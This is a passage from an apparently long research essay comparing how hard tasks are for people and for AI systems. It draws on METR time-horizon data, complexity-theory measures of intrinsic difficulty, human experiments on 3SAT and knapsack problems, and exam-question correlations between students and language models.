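Several readers of the essay replied that Narayanan was attacking a claim that nobody had made. One wrote that the paradox compares dealing with physical reality to dealing with abstractions. A chess position fits into 32 bytes, while no practical amount of data could fully describe a flower. This reading fits Moravec's words, but someone still has to choose the physical tasks, so the problem of selection remains. For example, judging the brightness of a picture is also perception, but it is trivial for machines.

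Defenders can also point out that robots still struggle with tasks engineers have worked on for years. For Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (2026), a reporter asked Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics and Scott Kuindersma, until recently at Boston Dynamics, whether their humanoid robots could handle any set of stairs or any doorway. "Not reliably," said Hurst, and Kuindersma didn't think the problem was totally solved. Stairs and doors are so common that it's hard to dismiss them as examples picked to make robots look bad.

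A commenter on the LessWrong post gave a more general defence. Tasks vary in difficulty by many orders of magnitude, and the range between what people find easy and what they find very hard is narrow by comparison. For any kind of task, a machine will usually be far above or far below that range. Once trivial and impossible tasks are set aside, mismatches would be the normal case. This argument fits arithmetic and early robots well, but it fits current language models less well, because they get some items right and others wrong on many of the tests that people take.

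### A sample that could settle the matter

A fair test needs a list of tasks compiled without AI in mind. O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database with about 19,000 task descriptions from more than 900 occupations, is the obvious candidate. Researchers have used it in two ways that lead to very different conclusions about maintenance work.

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, had three AI models rate the tasks on four features, including how much people differ in their skill at them, which Erdil's theory links to early automation. Management and science came out as most exposed to AI, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as least exposed. These ratings give only limited support to the paradox, because they build in the theory and no machine attempted the tasks. Mertens and colleagues had models attempt 6,648 O\*NET tasks, and the success rate was highest,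 at 69.0%, for installation, maintenance and repair. That result also reflects the choice of tasks, because the researchers had excluded purely physical work.

A better scheme would have five steps:

1. Choose the lists before testing anything. O\*NET covers only paid work, so add a list of household and leisure activities from diaries of how people spend their time.
2. Draw tasks at random, with no screening for whether AI could do them. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) did this for another purpose, drawing 200 task descriptions at random from the whole of O\*NET.
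3. Write a concrete version of each task and a rule for scoring it before seeing how any machine does.
4. Have a stated group of people and a stated set of machines attempt every task several times. Physical tasks go to robots, and a task that no robot can attempt counts as a failure.
5. Publish the rank correlation for each list, with the date.

A random sample of 200 tasks would be enough for a useful answer. If the true correlation were 0, 95% of such samples would give a correlation between about −0.14 and 0.14, so a result of −0.6 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Most of the expense would come from the physical tasks.

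Job lists have their own biases. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) notes that some O\*NET tasks may have changed or become obsolete, and that the database may lack newer ones. Job lists also tend to leave out work that machines do cheaply, because employers stop paying people to do it. Long calculations by hand, which are hard for people and easy for machines, have largely disappeared from jobs, and their absence would push the correlation upwards. Adding tasks from O\*NET's predecessor, the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which dates from the 1930s, would correct some of this bias.

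The result would also depend on which people took part. Reading an X-ray is nearly impossible for an untrained adult but routine for a radiologist, so the correlation across the same 200 tasks could be quite different for the general public than for workers trained in each job.

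## The view that people and machines mostly find the same things hard

If people and machines mostly find the same things hard, the time a task takes a person should be a good guide to whether a machine can do it. METR's time horizons depend on this assumption, and METR's data are also the best evidence for it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time-horizon method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and checked how closely the time people take on tasks correlates with machines' success on them.

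### Timing people and testing machines

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks. The 66 shortest take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, for example picking out the shell script from four files. Another 97 take from a minute to 30 hours, and the last seven are machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

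The people METR timed were professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Like new employees, they knew the field but had not seen the particular task before. Using people new to the task makes a big difference to the times. On a small set of real problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

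Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues averaged success over all the models and compared it with the logarithm of human time. They report an R² of 0.83 in one place and about 0.80 in another, so human time accounts for roughly four-fifths of the variation in average success between tasks. Success fell as human time rose, with a correlation of about −0.9, which is very strong evidence against a general reversal, at least in software. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Zhou and colleagues also found that language models fail more often on questions people consider harder.

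The fit is so close partly because the tasks cover such a wide range, with the longest taking about 100,000 times as long as the shortest. Within a narrower range the fit is weaker, just as body length predicts weight very well across animals from mice to whales but much less well among adult humans. Kwa and colleagues note that tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty for models, and Nguyen and Fithian found that human time hardly predicted machine difficulty at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Correlations between people and models also tend to be weaker on exam questions, which cover a narrower range.

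### From success rates to a time horizon

To get a time horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Rasch model, except that METR uses the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. The formula therefore assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for models as for people.

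On METR's original tasks the slope was about 0.6 on average, so doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours. For it to succeed 80% of the time, the odds of success must be 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3, so the task must be 2.3 halvings shorter than 10 hours, which is about 2 hours. The same formula gives the rest of the curve:

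| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 99% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 5 hours | 65% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

This agrees with the 80% horizons that Kwa and colleagues measured, which were 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons. Success rates fall fairly gradually as tasks get longer. A model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would fail a fifth of two-hour tasks and succeed at almost a quarter of 40-hour tasks, so human time predicts success much better across the whole range of task lengths than between two tasks of similar length.

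Nguyen and Fithian's extended Rasch model provides a check on the formula because it doesn't assume that machine difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. After rescaling, its ability scores for the AI systems match METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. So although human time predicts machine difficulty poorly in one part of the range, relying on it hardly changes how the AI systems compare with one another.

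Other researchers have reversed the method. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates a task's difficulty from models' results and uses it to predict how long people would need, which would make it unnecessary to time people on every new benchmark. This too can work only if difficulty for models and difficulty for people are closely related.

### METR's results up to November 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For models from 2024 alone, they doubled every 143 days, or less than five months. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The update adds tasks that should take people far longer than the earlier ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially,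 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Long horizons are difficult to measure because there are few long tasks and few people to time on them. The task set that METR (2026) introduced in January had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. The evidence that people and machines rank tasks similarly by difficulty is therefore weakest for the hardest tasks, which matter most for judging the newest models.

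Errors in the human times could also shift all the horizons together. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Another possible bias, which can't be tested with the available data, is that stronger engineers attempted the harder tasks. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and correcting them could change the doubling time too.

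METR's update also includes tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model with a long time horizon on checkable tasks therefore can't necessarily do everything a person can do in the same time.

Real work may be harder for models than METR's tasks of the same length. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolation is itself uncertain, but gaps this large suggest that the relation between human time and machine success varies a lot between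 settings.

### Human time works less well across domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had already found large differences between kinds of task. It estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks, most of which had published scores and some information about how long the items take people. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, contest mathematics and science questions. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks done through a computer's screen or a web browser. These shorter horizons were growing at a similar rate but were about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving software was improving much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

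With gaps this large, the time people need can easily put tasks from different domains in the wrong order of difficulty for a model. Suppose a model has a horizon of 100 minutes for science questions and 2 minutes for using a browser, with a slope of 0.6 in both. It would then succeed at 61% of science questions that take a person an hour, but at only 31% of browser tasks that take five minutes. Human time would order tasks correctly within each domain, but it would wrongly predict that the hour-long science questions are harder for the model than the five-minute browser tasks.

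These figures are from early 2025, and some are rough. METR had no results by task length for OSWorld, the main screen-based benchmark, so it assumed the slope it had found for software. Part of the gap may have come from inaccurate mouse clicks rather than from how hard the tasks are to think through. OSWorld's developers observed that such clicks caused 75% of the failures they examined.

Even within a domain, a measure that seems close to human time can fail to predict how well a model does. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes, and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop for videos at least 15 times as long. METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from another video benchmark and found little or no relation between its success and the length of the relevant clips. But people can skip through a video, so its length isn't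 the time they need to answer. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

Nguyen and Fithian cite the job tasks that Mertens and colleagues tested as another case where the time people take on a task was a poor predictor of AI success. Those tasks came from many occupations, so we would expect this result if human time predicts AI success well within a single domain but not across several.

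Some differences remain even among software tasks of the same length. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working, and found that models did worse on the messier ones. The time people take may not fully reflect messiness, since a person can be used to working in messy situations.

### Evidence from reasoning and language

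Another approach compares how much effort people and models put in. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers can count the tokens, or pieces of text, they produce. De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared these counts with people's response times on seven kinds of reasoning problem. Within each kind, problems that took people longer tended to take the models more tokens. The order of the kinds was also similar for people and models, with arithmetic needing the least effort and the abstract visual puzzles of the ARC test the most.

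The agreement across kinds of problem is valuable because METR's measure does worst there. But all seven kinds are self-contained reasoning problems, so they are less varied than a set that includes driving or using a mouse. More effort also doesn't necessarily mean more failure, since a sum with more digits takes more writing for any solver who works step by step, even one that never makes a mistake.

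*HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compares people with 13 embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The comparison covers four kinds of task, in up to four languages each: sorting texts into categories, grouping them without given categories, ranking documents by relevance, and rating how similar two sentences are. Across the 14 combinations of task and language, the rank correlation between the human scores and the average model scores is 0.64. With the single best model it is 0.44, which could well be chance with so few combinations.

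In English, both people and the average model scored highest on ranking documents, followed by rating similarity, sorting and then grouping. They differed most on sorting Arabic texts by sentiment, where people had their best result, 95%, but the best model scored only 77.5%. This is probably because the models were trained on much less Arabic than English.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each kind of task has its own scoring measure. People scored 87 for ranking documents and 67 for grouping texts, but those scores are on different scales, so they don't show that grouping is harder. The different scales could also raise or lower the scores of people and models together. In addition, the human scores come from only one or two people per task. When two people grouped scientific papers by topic, they agreed no more than they would have by chance. A low score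 on that task may mean only that it has no clear right answer, in which case people and models would both do badly even if they didn't find the same things hard.

### Length or difficulty?

A more basic problem with using human time to measure difficulty is that long tasks usually have more steps, and any solver can make a mistake at each one. If a task consists entirely of easy steps, and people and machines both have a 1% chance of getting each step wrong, the chance of finishing without a mistake is 80% for 22 steps and 50% for 69. People and machines would rank such tasks in the same order of difficulty, but only because some were longer than others.

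METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than as one long task, because different people could do them separately. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem. But such a task still has many steps, and some of METR's results suggest that getting through them is a large part of the challenge. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failures by GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 most often failed by repeating actions that hadn't worked, and half of o1's failures came from giving up too early. Only 13 of the 63 failures were mainly errors of reasoning or mental arithmetic.

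A task's length can also cause failures, even when a model already knows what to do. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) tested models that had been given the knowledge and plan they needed. In models that answered without reasoning first, earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. When Qwen3 reasoned before each answer, its accuracy was still fairly stable at the hundredth turn.

But random mistakes can't explain all of METR's results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, considers whether agents have a constant chance of failing for each minute of human time. If so, the success rate would halve each time the task length increased by the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would have an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours, about a third as long. The measured 80% horizons are about a fifth of the 50% horizons, so success falls more gradually than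 it would with a constant chance of failure. That could happen if some tasks have a much higher chance of failure per minute than others.

Repeated runs of the same task are stronger evidence. METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had a 50% chance of success, then with METR's usual six runs per task, only about 3% of tasks would be all successes or all failures, rather than about two-thirds. Something about the tasks other than their length must make them easy or hard for GPT-5. Human completion times don't identify what it is, and people may or may not find the same tasks hard.

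In Kwa and colleagues' data, people not only took more time on the longer tasks but also failed at them more often. They succeeded in 95% of attempts at the shortest tasks but only 51% of attempts at the longer ones. These failure rates don't separate length from difficulty, though, because the longer tasks also had more steps. METR also thinks that many of the human failures had causes that don't apply to models.

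The most direct test would compare tasks that take people the same time but have different human failure rates. If people and machines find the same tasks hard for reasons other than length, models should fail more often on the tasks that people fail more often. The test would need many more people than METR usually uses, because its four or so human attempts per task are too few to measure failure rates well. Researchers could also give people and models correct partial solutions that stop at different points, and see how often each group finishes from there. If both groups usually fail until the partial solution includes one particular step, that step is hard for both. If their chances instead improve gradually as fewer steps remain, the length of the task is the more likely cause.

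## The view that difficulty depends on the solver

Human completion times and failure rates both measure a task's difficulty by having someone attempt it. If there is no other way to measure difficulty, then a task can be hard only relative to whoever attempts it. The alternative is that some tasks are harder than others regardless of who attempts them, and that the performance of people and machines reflects, more or less closely, the same underlying difficulty.

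A computer processor can multiply two ten-digit numbers with a single instruction. A person using the method taught at school multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which makes 100 single-digit products, and then adds up ten rows of figures. Most people would find this tedious on paper and exhausting in their heads, though competitors at the Mental Calculation World Cup can multiply eight-digit numbers mentally in under a minute.

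For a language model, the difficulty of a calculation depends on whether it can use tools or write out its working, and on how many attempts it gets. If it can run a line of code, the calculation is as easy for it as for a processor. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models get over 90% of three-digit products right without written reasoning, but even the leading models can't do five-digit products unless they write out their steps. The models in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens to work through a single calculation. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), the model R1-14B solved 14% of one set of base-7 multiplications on the first attempt and 84% within 32 attempts.

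An intrinsic measure would have to give this multiplication one difficulty that holds for all these solvers.

### Counting steps

Computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, has the best-developed measures of difficulty defined without reference to a particular solver. But it mainly deals with families of problems, such as multiplying two n-digit numbers. The school method for multiplication needs n² single-digit products, so doubling the number of digits quadruples the work. The theory usually classifies a family by how quickly the work grows in the worst cases as the problems get larger, using the best possible method.

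This doesn't give a difficulty for one particular multiplication. Even the figure of 100 products describes the school method rather than the task. In 1960 the mathematician Anatoly Karatsuba discovered that three multiplications of half-length numbers can replace four. This reduces the count for two ten-digit numbers to about 75, but requires some extra addition.

Typical cases of a problem can also be much easier than the worst ones, as with the nine-by-nine Sudoku that a laptop solves instantly. Acuña and Parada (2010), in *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, use this to explain how people find nearly optimal routes in the travelling salesman problem. They suggest that only a small portion of cases are really hard, and that people do well on typical ones by improving the parts of a route most likely to be poor.

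### The problem of the stored answer

Counting the steps for a single item doesn't work either, because the fastest program for any one item already contains the answer. A program for multiplying two particular ten-digit numbers, for example, only has to print their stored product. The same is true of any finite list of items, since a program can look up all the answers in a table.

Ko, Orponen and colleagues (1991), in *Instance Complexity*, deal with this by counting the length of the program. They consider problems with yes-or-no answers, and define the instance complexity of an item as the length of the shortest program that:

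- answers that item correctly;
- never answers any other item of the same problem wrongly, though it may reply "don't know";
- always finishes within a stated time limit.

A program can meet these conditions by storing one item with its answer and replying "don't know" to everything else. An item's instance complexity therefore can't be much greater than the length of its shortest description. Ko and colleagues suggest calling an item intrinsically hard if its instance complexity is close to that maximum, meaning that no method does much better than memorising it.

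They conjectured that every problem too hard to solve within the time limit has infinitely many of these items. Buhrman and Orponen (1996), in *Random Strings Make Hard Instances*, proved this for some important classes, including the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. But Kummer (1994), in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Instance Complexity of Recursively Enumerable Sets*, had already found an exception, a problem that no single program can solve completely but whose items all have instance complexities far below the maximum. So intrinsically hard items exist, but a problem can be very hard as a whole without having any.

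Instance complexity is little help in measuring the difficulty of multiplication. Multiplication can be turned into a yes-or-no problem by asking whether a given number is the product of two others. One short program answers every such question quickly, so no item can have an instance complexity greater than that program's length. The measure may therefore give 2 × 3 almost the same difficulty as a ten-digit multiplication.

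A program's length also depends on the programming language. Ko and colleagues show that there is a universal language in which, given a slightly looser time limit, an item's instance complexity exceeds its value in any other language by at most a constant, which is the same for every item. The constant hardly matters for items that take millions of bits to describe, but two ten-digit numbers take only about eight bytes, and a program that translates one language into another can easily take thousands. Two languages could therefore put short items in completely different orders, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either. Choosing the language is partly choosing the solver, since a language with multiplication built in is rather like a person who already knows how to multiply.

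### Difficulty as the effort of finding a solution

The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that counts running time as well as length. It is called Kt, and it is the smallest value of this sum over all programs that produce the answer:

Kt = length of the program in bits + log₂(number of steps it runs for)

The sum comes from imagining a search through all possible programs, starting with the shortest. There are about 2^L programs of length L, so if the right one runs for S steps, finding it takes about 2^L × S steps. Each extra bit of length doubles that number. Its base-2 logarithm is L + log₂ S. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a value of 30, so a search would take about 2^30 steps, or roughly a billion, to find it.

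In *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, Hernández-Orallo (2015) builds on Levin's idea and defines a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the number of computing steps needed to find an acceptable method for it, including the steps spent trying methods and checking that they work. The definition separates finding a method from applying it. For example, a person using long multiplication on ten-digit numbers mostly needs patience rather than the insight needed to invent the method.

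Hernández-Orallo argues that a single item has no difficulty except as part of a larger task. The answer to both 6/3 and 1252/626 is 2. If a task consisted of only one of these divisions, the simplest method would be to reply "2" without dividing. 1252/626 is harder than 6/3 only if it belongs to a task with many divisions, where a general method is useful. Its difficulty then depends on the method. The division 13528/13528 is easy for anyone who notices that the numbers are equal, but a general method might take more steps on it than on 1252/626.

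Hernández-Orallo still gives each item a difficulty by looking for the best method for the whole task at each level of accuracy, starting with the least accurate. The item's difficulty is the effort of the first of these methods that handles it acceptably. An item is therefore easy if even a crude method gets it right, and hard if it needs a special rule of its own.

Another of Hernández-Orallo's examples shows how much this can depend on the accuracy required. Researchers have tested dolphins, sea lions and many other animals on choosing between two panels with different numbers of dots. A program can do well at choosing the panel with fewer dots without counting them. It picks random points on each panel and chooses the panel where fewer points land on a dot. With 100 points per panel it is right about 87% of the time, and with 10 points about 75%. Many studies accept 80% as success, so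 by that standard the task doesn't require counting. Pairs of panels whose dots cover similar areas are hard for this program, but a program that counts finds all pairs about equally easy.

Hernández-Orallo's definition also needs a reference machine on which to count the steps. Two division methods can be equally short and equally fast overall but differ in which of two divisions takes them longer. And for many real tasks, finding the best method would take far too much computation.

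### Measuring difficulty for a stated solver

Other measures include the solver in the definition. In the Rasch model, the solver is the population that took the test. *Instance hardness* is a similar measure for machine-learning programs that sort items into categories. Researchers train several learning algorithms on other items and record the probability each one gives to the correct category. The item's hardness is 1 minus the average of those probabilities. This is close to a failure rate across a group of people, and using different algorithms can change which items rank as harder.

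Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, measure how much a question helps a model to find the answer. They start from the example of encryption. If someone encrypts a film review, the text still contains all the information about whether the reviewer liked the film, since a solver with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But a model that can't decrypt it will find the review much harder to classify. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore count only the information that a given family of models can use. For a question x with the correct answer y, the formula is:

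PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g\[∅\](y) + log₂ g′\[x\](y)

PVI stands for pointwise V-information, where V is the family of models. It compares the probability a model gives to the correct answer without seeing the question with the probability from a model that sees it. The higher the PVI, the easier the item. Ethayarajh and colleagues get these probabilities by training one copy of a model on the answers alone and another on the questions and answers together. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) instead estimates PVI by prompting a model.

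Suppose the ten-digit multiplication comes with four possible answers, all equally likely in advance:

| Solver | Probability without the question | Probability with the question | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the whole multiplication | 0.25 | 1 | 2 bits |
| Works out only the last digit, which rules out two answers | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Can't read the numbers | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 bits |
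| Uses a faulty method that favours a wrong answer | 0.25 | 0.125 | −1 bit |

A solver with unlimited computing power would get 2 bits of information from every multiplication problem with four equally likely answers, including 2 × 3. On this measure, such problems differ in difficulty only because of the solver's limits.

PVI also depends on what else is in the dataset. Ethayarajh and colleagues would expect the sentence "That was great!" to have a different PVI among restaurant reviews than among film reviews.

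In practice, the same items are often hard for different models. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared four language models and found that the correlations between their PVI values were above 0.8 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and between 0.4 and 0.65 on a test of whether sentences are grammatical. The values also fitted people's judgments of difficulty. The correlations between models are weak evidence for intrinsic difficulty, though, because all four had similar designs. An item can also be hard for several models because its official answer is wrong. The ten hardest items in the grammar test included "Cynthia chewed.", which the test counts as ungrammatical, though many people would accept it.

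### Evidence that some difficulty is intrinsic

Measures developed for computers may not predict anything about people. According to the review *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, whether they do is basically an open empirical question, because there is no formal description of how the brain computes.

The best evidence that they do predict human performance comes from Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*. Each participant worked on many examples of one yes-or-no problem:

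| Problem | Question | Size | Time allowed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | Can a selection of items reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit? | 6 items | 25 seconds | 83% |
| Travelling salesperson | Is there a route through all the cities that is no longer than a given length? | 20 cities | 40 seconds | 85% |
| 3SAT | Can each variable be set to true or false so that every condition holds? | 5 variables | 110 seconds | 87% |

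The knapsack results came from an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers. In the 3SAT version, each condition was shown as a light bulb with three switches under it, and participants had to judge whether they could light all the bulbs at once.

One of the measures is the distance between the target and the best result that anyone could achieve. Suppose the items in a knapsack problem are worth $100 in total, and the best selection within the weight limit is worth $60. If the target is $59, the distance is 1/100, or 0.01. If the target is $30 or $90, the distance is 0.3. Problems with a smaller distance should be harder, and people did get them wrong more often. The distance explained 74% of the variation in accuracy between travelling salesperson problems and 47% between knapsack problems. Franco and colleagues call this distance instance complexity, but Ko and colleagues defined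 a different measure with the same name.

For 3SAT the distance explained only 17%. This may be partly because every 3SAT item in the experiment that had a solution had a distance of zero. The number of solutions predicted accuracy more consistently. In all three problems, among items with at least one solution, people were more accurate on those with more solutions.

Franco and colleagues also looked at how constrained each item was. A random 3SAT problem almost always has a solution when it has few conditions per variable, and almost never when it has many. In large problems the change happens abruptly at about 4.27 conditions per variable, and computer programs take longest near that threshold. The other two problems have similar thresholds, and people were less accurate near the threshold in all three.

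These results also help separate difficulty from length, which is hard to do with METR's data. People took longer on 3SAT items with more conditions, but they weren't significantly less accurate. They even spent more time on items far above the threshold than on items near it, although they got more of the far items right. So items near the threshold were harder in a way that their length doesn't explain.

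Researchers disagree about whether language models show the same pattern. *SATURN* (2025) argues that the threshold is barely noticeable when people or language models reason through these problems step by step. It uses a separate formula to estimate difficulty for models, in which difficulty rises with the number of variables and conditions. The accuracy of Franco and colleagues' participants is evidence against this claim about people. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, found the threshold pattern in language models. They turned 3SAT problems into puzzles about ordering food to suit a group of people. Models such as GPT-4o did well far from the threshold, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near it. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, did better near the threshold than the other models away from it. Unlike people and the other models,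 R1 was about as accurate on problems with few solutions as on problems with many. So a feature that makes a problem easier for people and weaker models may make little difference to a stronger model.

The threshold results suggest that people, search programs and language models share part of their difficulty ranking, but other solvers may not share it. For example, a knapsack problem with six items has 64 possible combinations. A program that always checks all 64 takes the same time on every such problem, so they are all equally difficult for it. Franco and colleagues infer that people, like good search programs, rule out many combinations without trying them. The shared ranking may therefore depend on solvers having similar methods.

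Other research on the knapsack problem also leaves room for this explanation. Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, found that people do worse on knapsack problems that are more complex by a computer-science measure. *Not so smart?*, an experiment on "smart" drugs, uses a measure called Sahni-k, which is based on the rule of adding the item with the highest value for its weight until the knapsack is full. Sahni-k is the number of items that someone has to put in first for the rule to find the best selection, so it is 0 when the rule works on its own. People solve fewer problems correctly as Sahni-k rises. But because the measure depends on this rule, it may predict human performance because people use something like the rule, and not because the problems are hard for every solver.

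The experiments also compare only items of the same kind and size. Franco and colleagues used pilot tests to set sizes and time limits so that the travelling salesperson and 3SAT problems were neither too easy nor too hard, aiming for about 85% accuracy on 3SAT. The results therefore can't show whether a knapsack problem is intrinsically harder than a 3SAT problem, let alone harder than a physical task such as turning a sock inside out.

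*A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (2025) found that the presentation of problems like these affects how well language models solve them. Franco and colleagues suggest that changing how a problem looks might raise or lower people's overall accuracy without changing which items are harder, but they did not test this.

### What follows from the definition

If difficulty depends on the solver, people and machines have separate difficulty rankings by definition. The rankings can still agree, since two solvers can fail at very different rates and find the same tasks hardest. If difficulty is intrinsic, there is only one true ranking, though a person or a machine can still fail at easy tasks and succeed at hard ones.

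A solver-relative definition doesn't determine whether the rankings of tasks by difficulty agree between people and machines, so when researchers measure failure rates, either agreement or disagreement is a real finding. For example, METR found that models fail more often on tasks that take people longer, and Franco and colleagues found that people struggle near the same threshold as computer programs. The definition does imply that neither ranking is the correct one, and that a correlation holds only for the people, machines and setups that researchers tested.

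The setup in which a model is tested can greatly affect whether it finds the same tasks difficult as people do. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that a language model's accuracy at multiplication depends strongly on the total number of digits times the number of nonzero digits. For two ten-digit numbers with no zeros, this measure is 20 × 20, or 400. If each number has only two nonzero digits, it is 20 × 4, or 80. The second multiplication is also much easier for a person with pen and paper, who needs only 4 single-digit products instead of 100. People and models would probably rank a set of multiplications in much the same order. If the model could use a calculator, it would get nearly all of them right, and the correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for the model would mostly disappear, even though neither the people nor the model had changed.

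## How well the rankings agree on exam questions and images

Exams are useful for comparing the two rankings because hundreds or thousands of students have answered each question and the examiners have kept the results. On the exams that researchers have tested, questions that are harder for people also tend to be harder for language models, but the tendency is weak. The rank correlations are mostly between 0.1 and 0.4, far below the correlation of about 0.9 that Kwa and colleagues found between how long software tasks take people and how often models fail at them.

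### Four exams and 21 models

In December 2025 Ming Li, Han Chen and colleagues published the broadest of these comparisons, *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*. They gave 21 language models questions from the US medical licensing exam (USMLE), Cambridge English reading tests, and the two halves of the SAT, a US college admission test. The sets range from 667 questions for the USMLE to 1,385 for SAT maths. Students had already answered all of the questions, with more than 300 medical students trying each USMLE question.

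Li and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty for machines by treating the models as a class of students and fitting the Rasch model to their right and wrong answers. The last three columns below give the share of all questions that at least 19 of the 21 models solved, the same share for the third of questions hardest for people, and the share of questions in the easiest third for people that most models failed.

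| Exam | Rank correlation with difficulty for people | Nearly all models solved: all questions | Nearly all models solved: hardest third for people | Most models failed: easiest third for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge reading | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT maths | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% | 1.3% |

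With a correlation of 0.39, if you pick two questions at random, the one that is harder for students is also harder for the models about 63% of the time, ignoring ties. With a correlation of 0.13, this falls to about 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

The last two columns are very lopsided. Nearly all the models solved most of the medical questions that people find hardest, and there were almost no easy questions that most models failed. This asymmetry reflects the models' overall ability more than how they rank the questions. If the models ranked the questions exactly as the students did but were much better at all of them, they would also solve most of the hard questions and almost never fail an easy one.

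A better check is to compare the third of an exam's questions that students found hardest with the rest. In medicine, 70% of the hardest third were solved by nearly all the models, compared with about 78% of the other questions, so difficulty for students made little difference. In SAT maths, the figures were 32% and about 66%. When students find a maths question hard, it is therefore much more likely that at least a few models will get it wrong.

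Those few models were usually the weaker ones. The 21, all now more than a year old, include Llama 2 7B, a small 2023 model that got 23% of the SAT maths questions right, and GPT-5, which got 92%. Since the strong models made few mistakes, the machine ranking depends mostly on which questions the older and smaller models missed.

### What models guess about difficulty

Li and colleagues measured models' own mistakes and, separately, their estimates of what students find hard. For the estimates, they showed each model the question along with the correct answer and asked how difficult it was. For the average model, the correlations between these estimates and the students' results were 0.13 for the USMLE, 0.30 for Cambridge, 0.29 for SAT reading and writing, and 0.41 for SAT maths.

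These correlations are almost the same as those based on the models' mistakes. The paper concludes that mistakes match human difficulty even less well than guesses do, but that is true only of the better guessers. The best model on each exam reached a correlation between 0.36 and 0.56.

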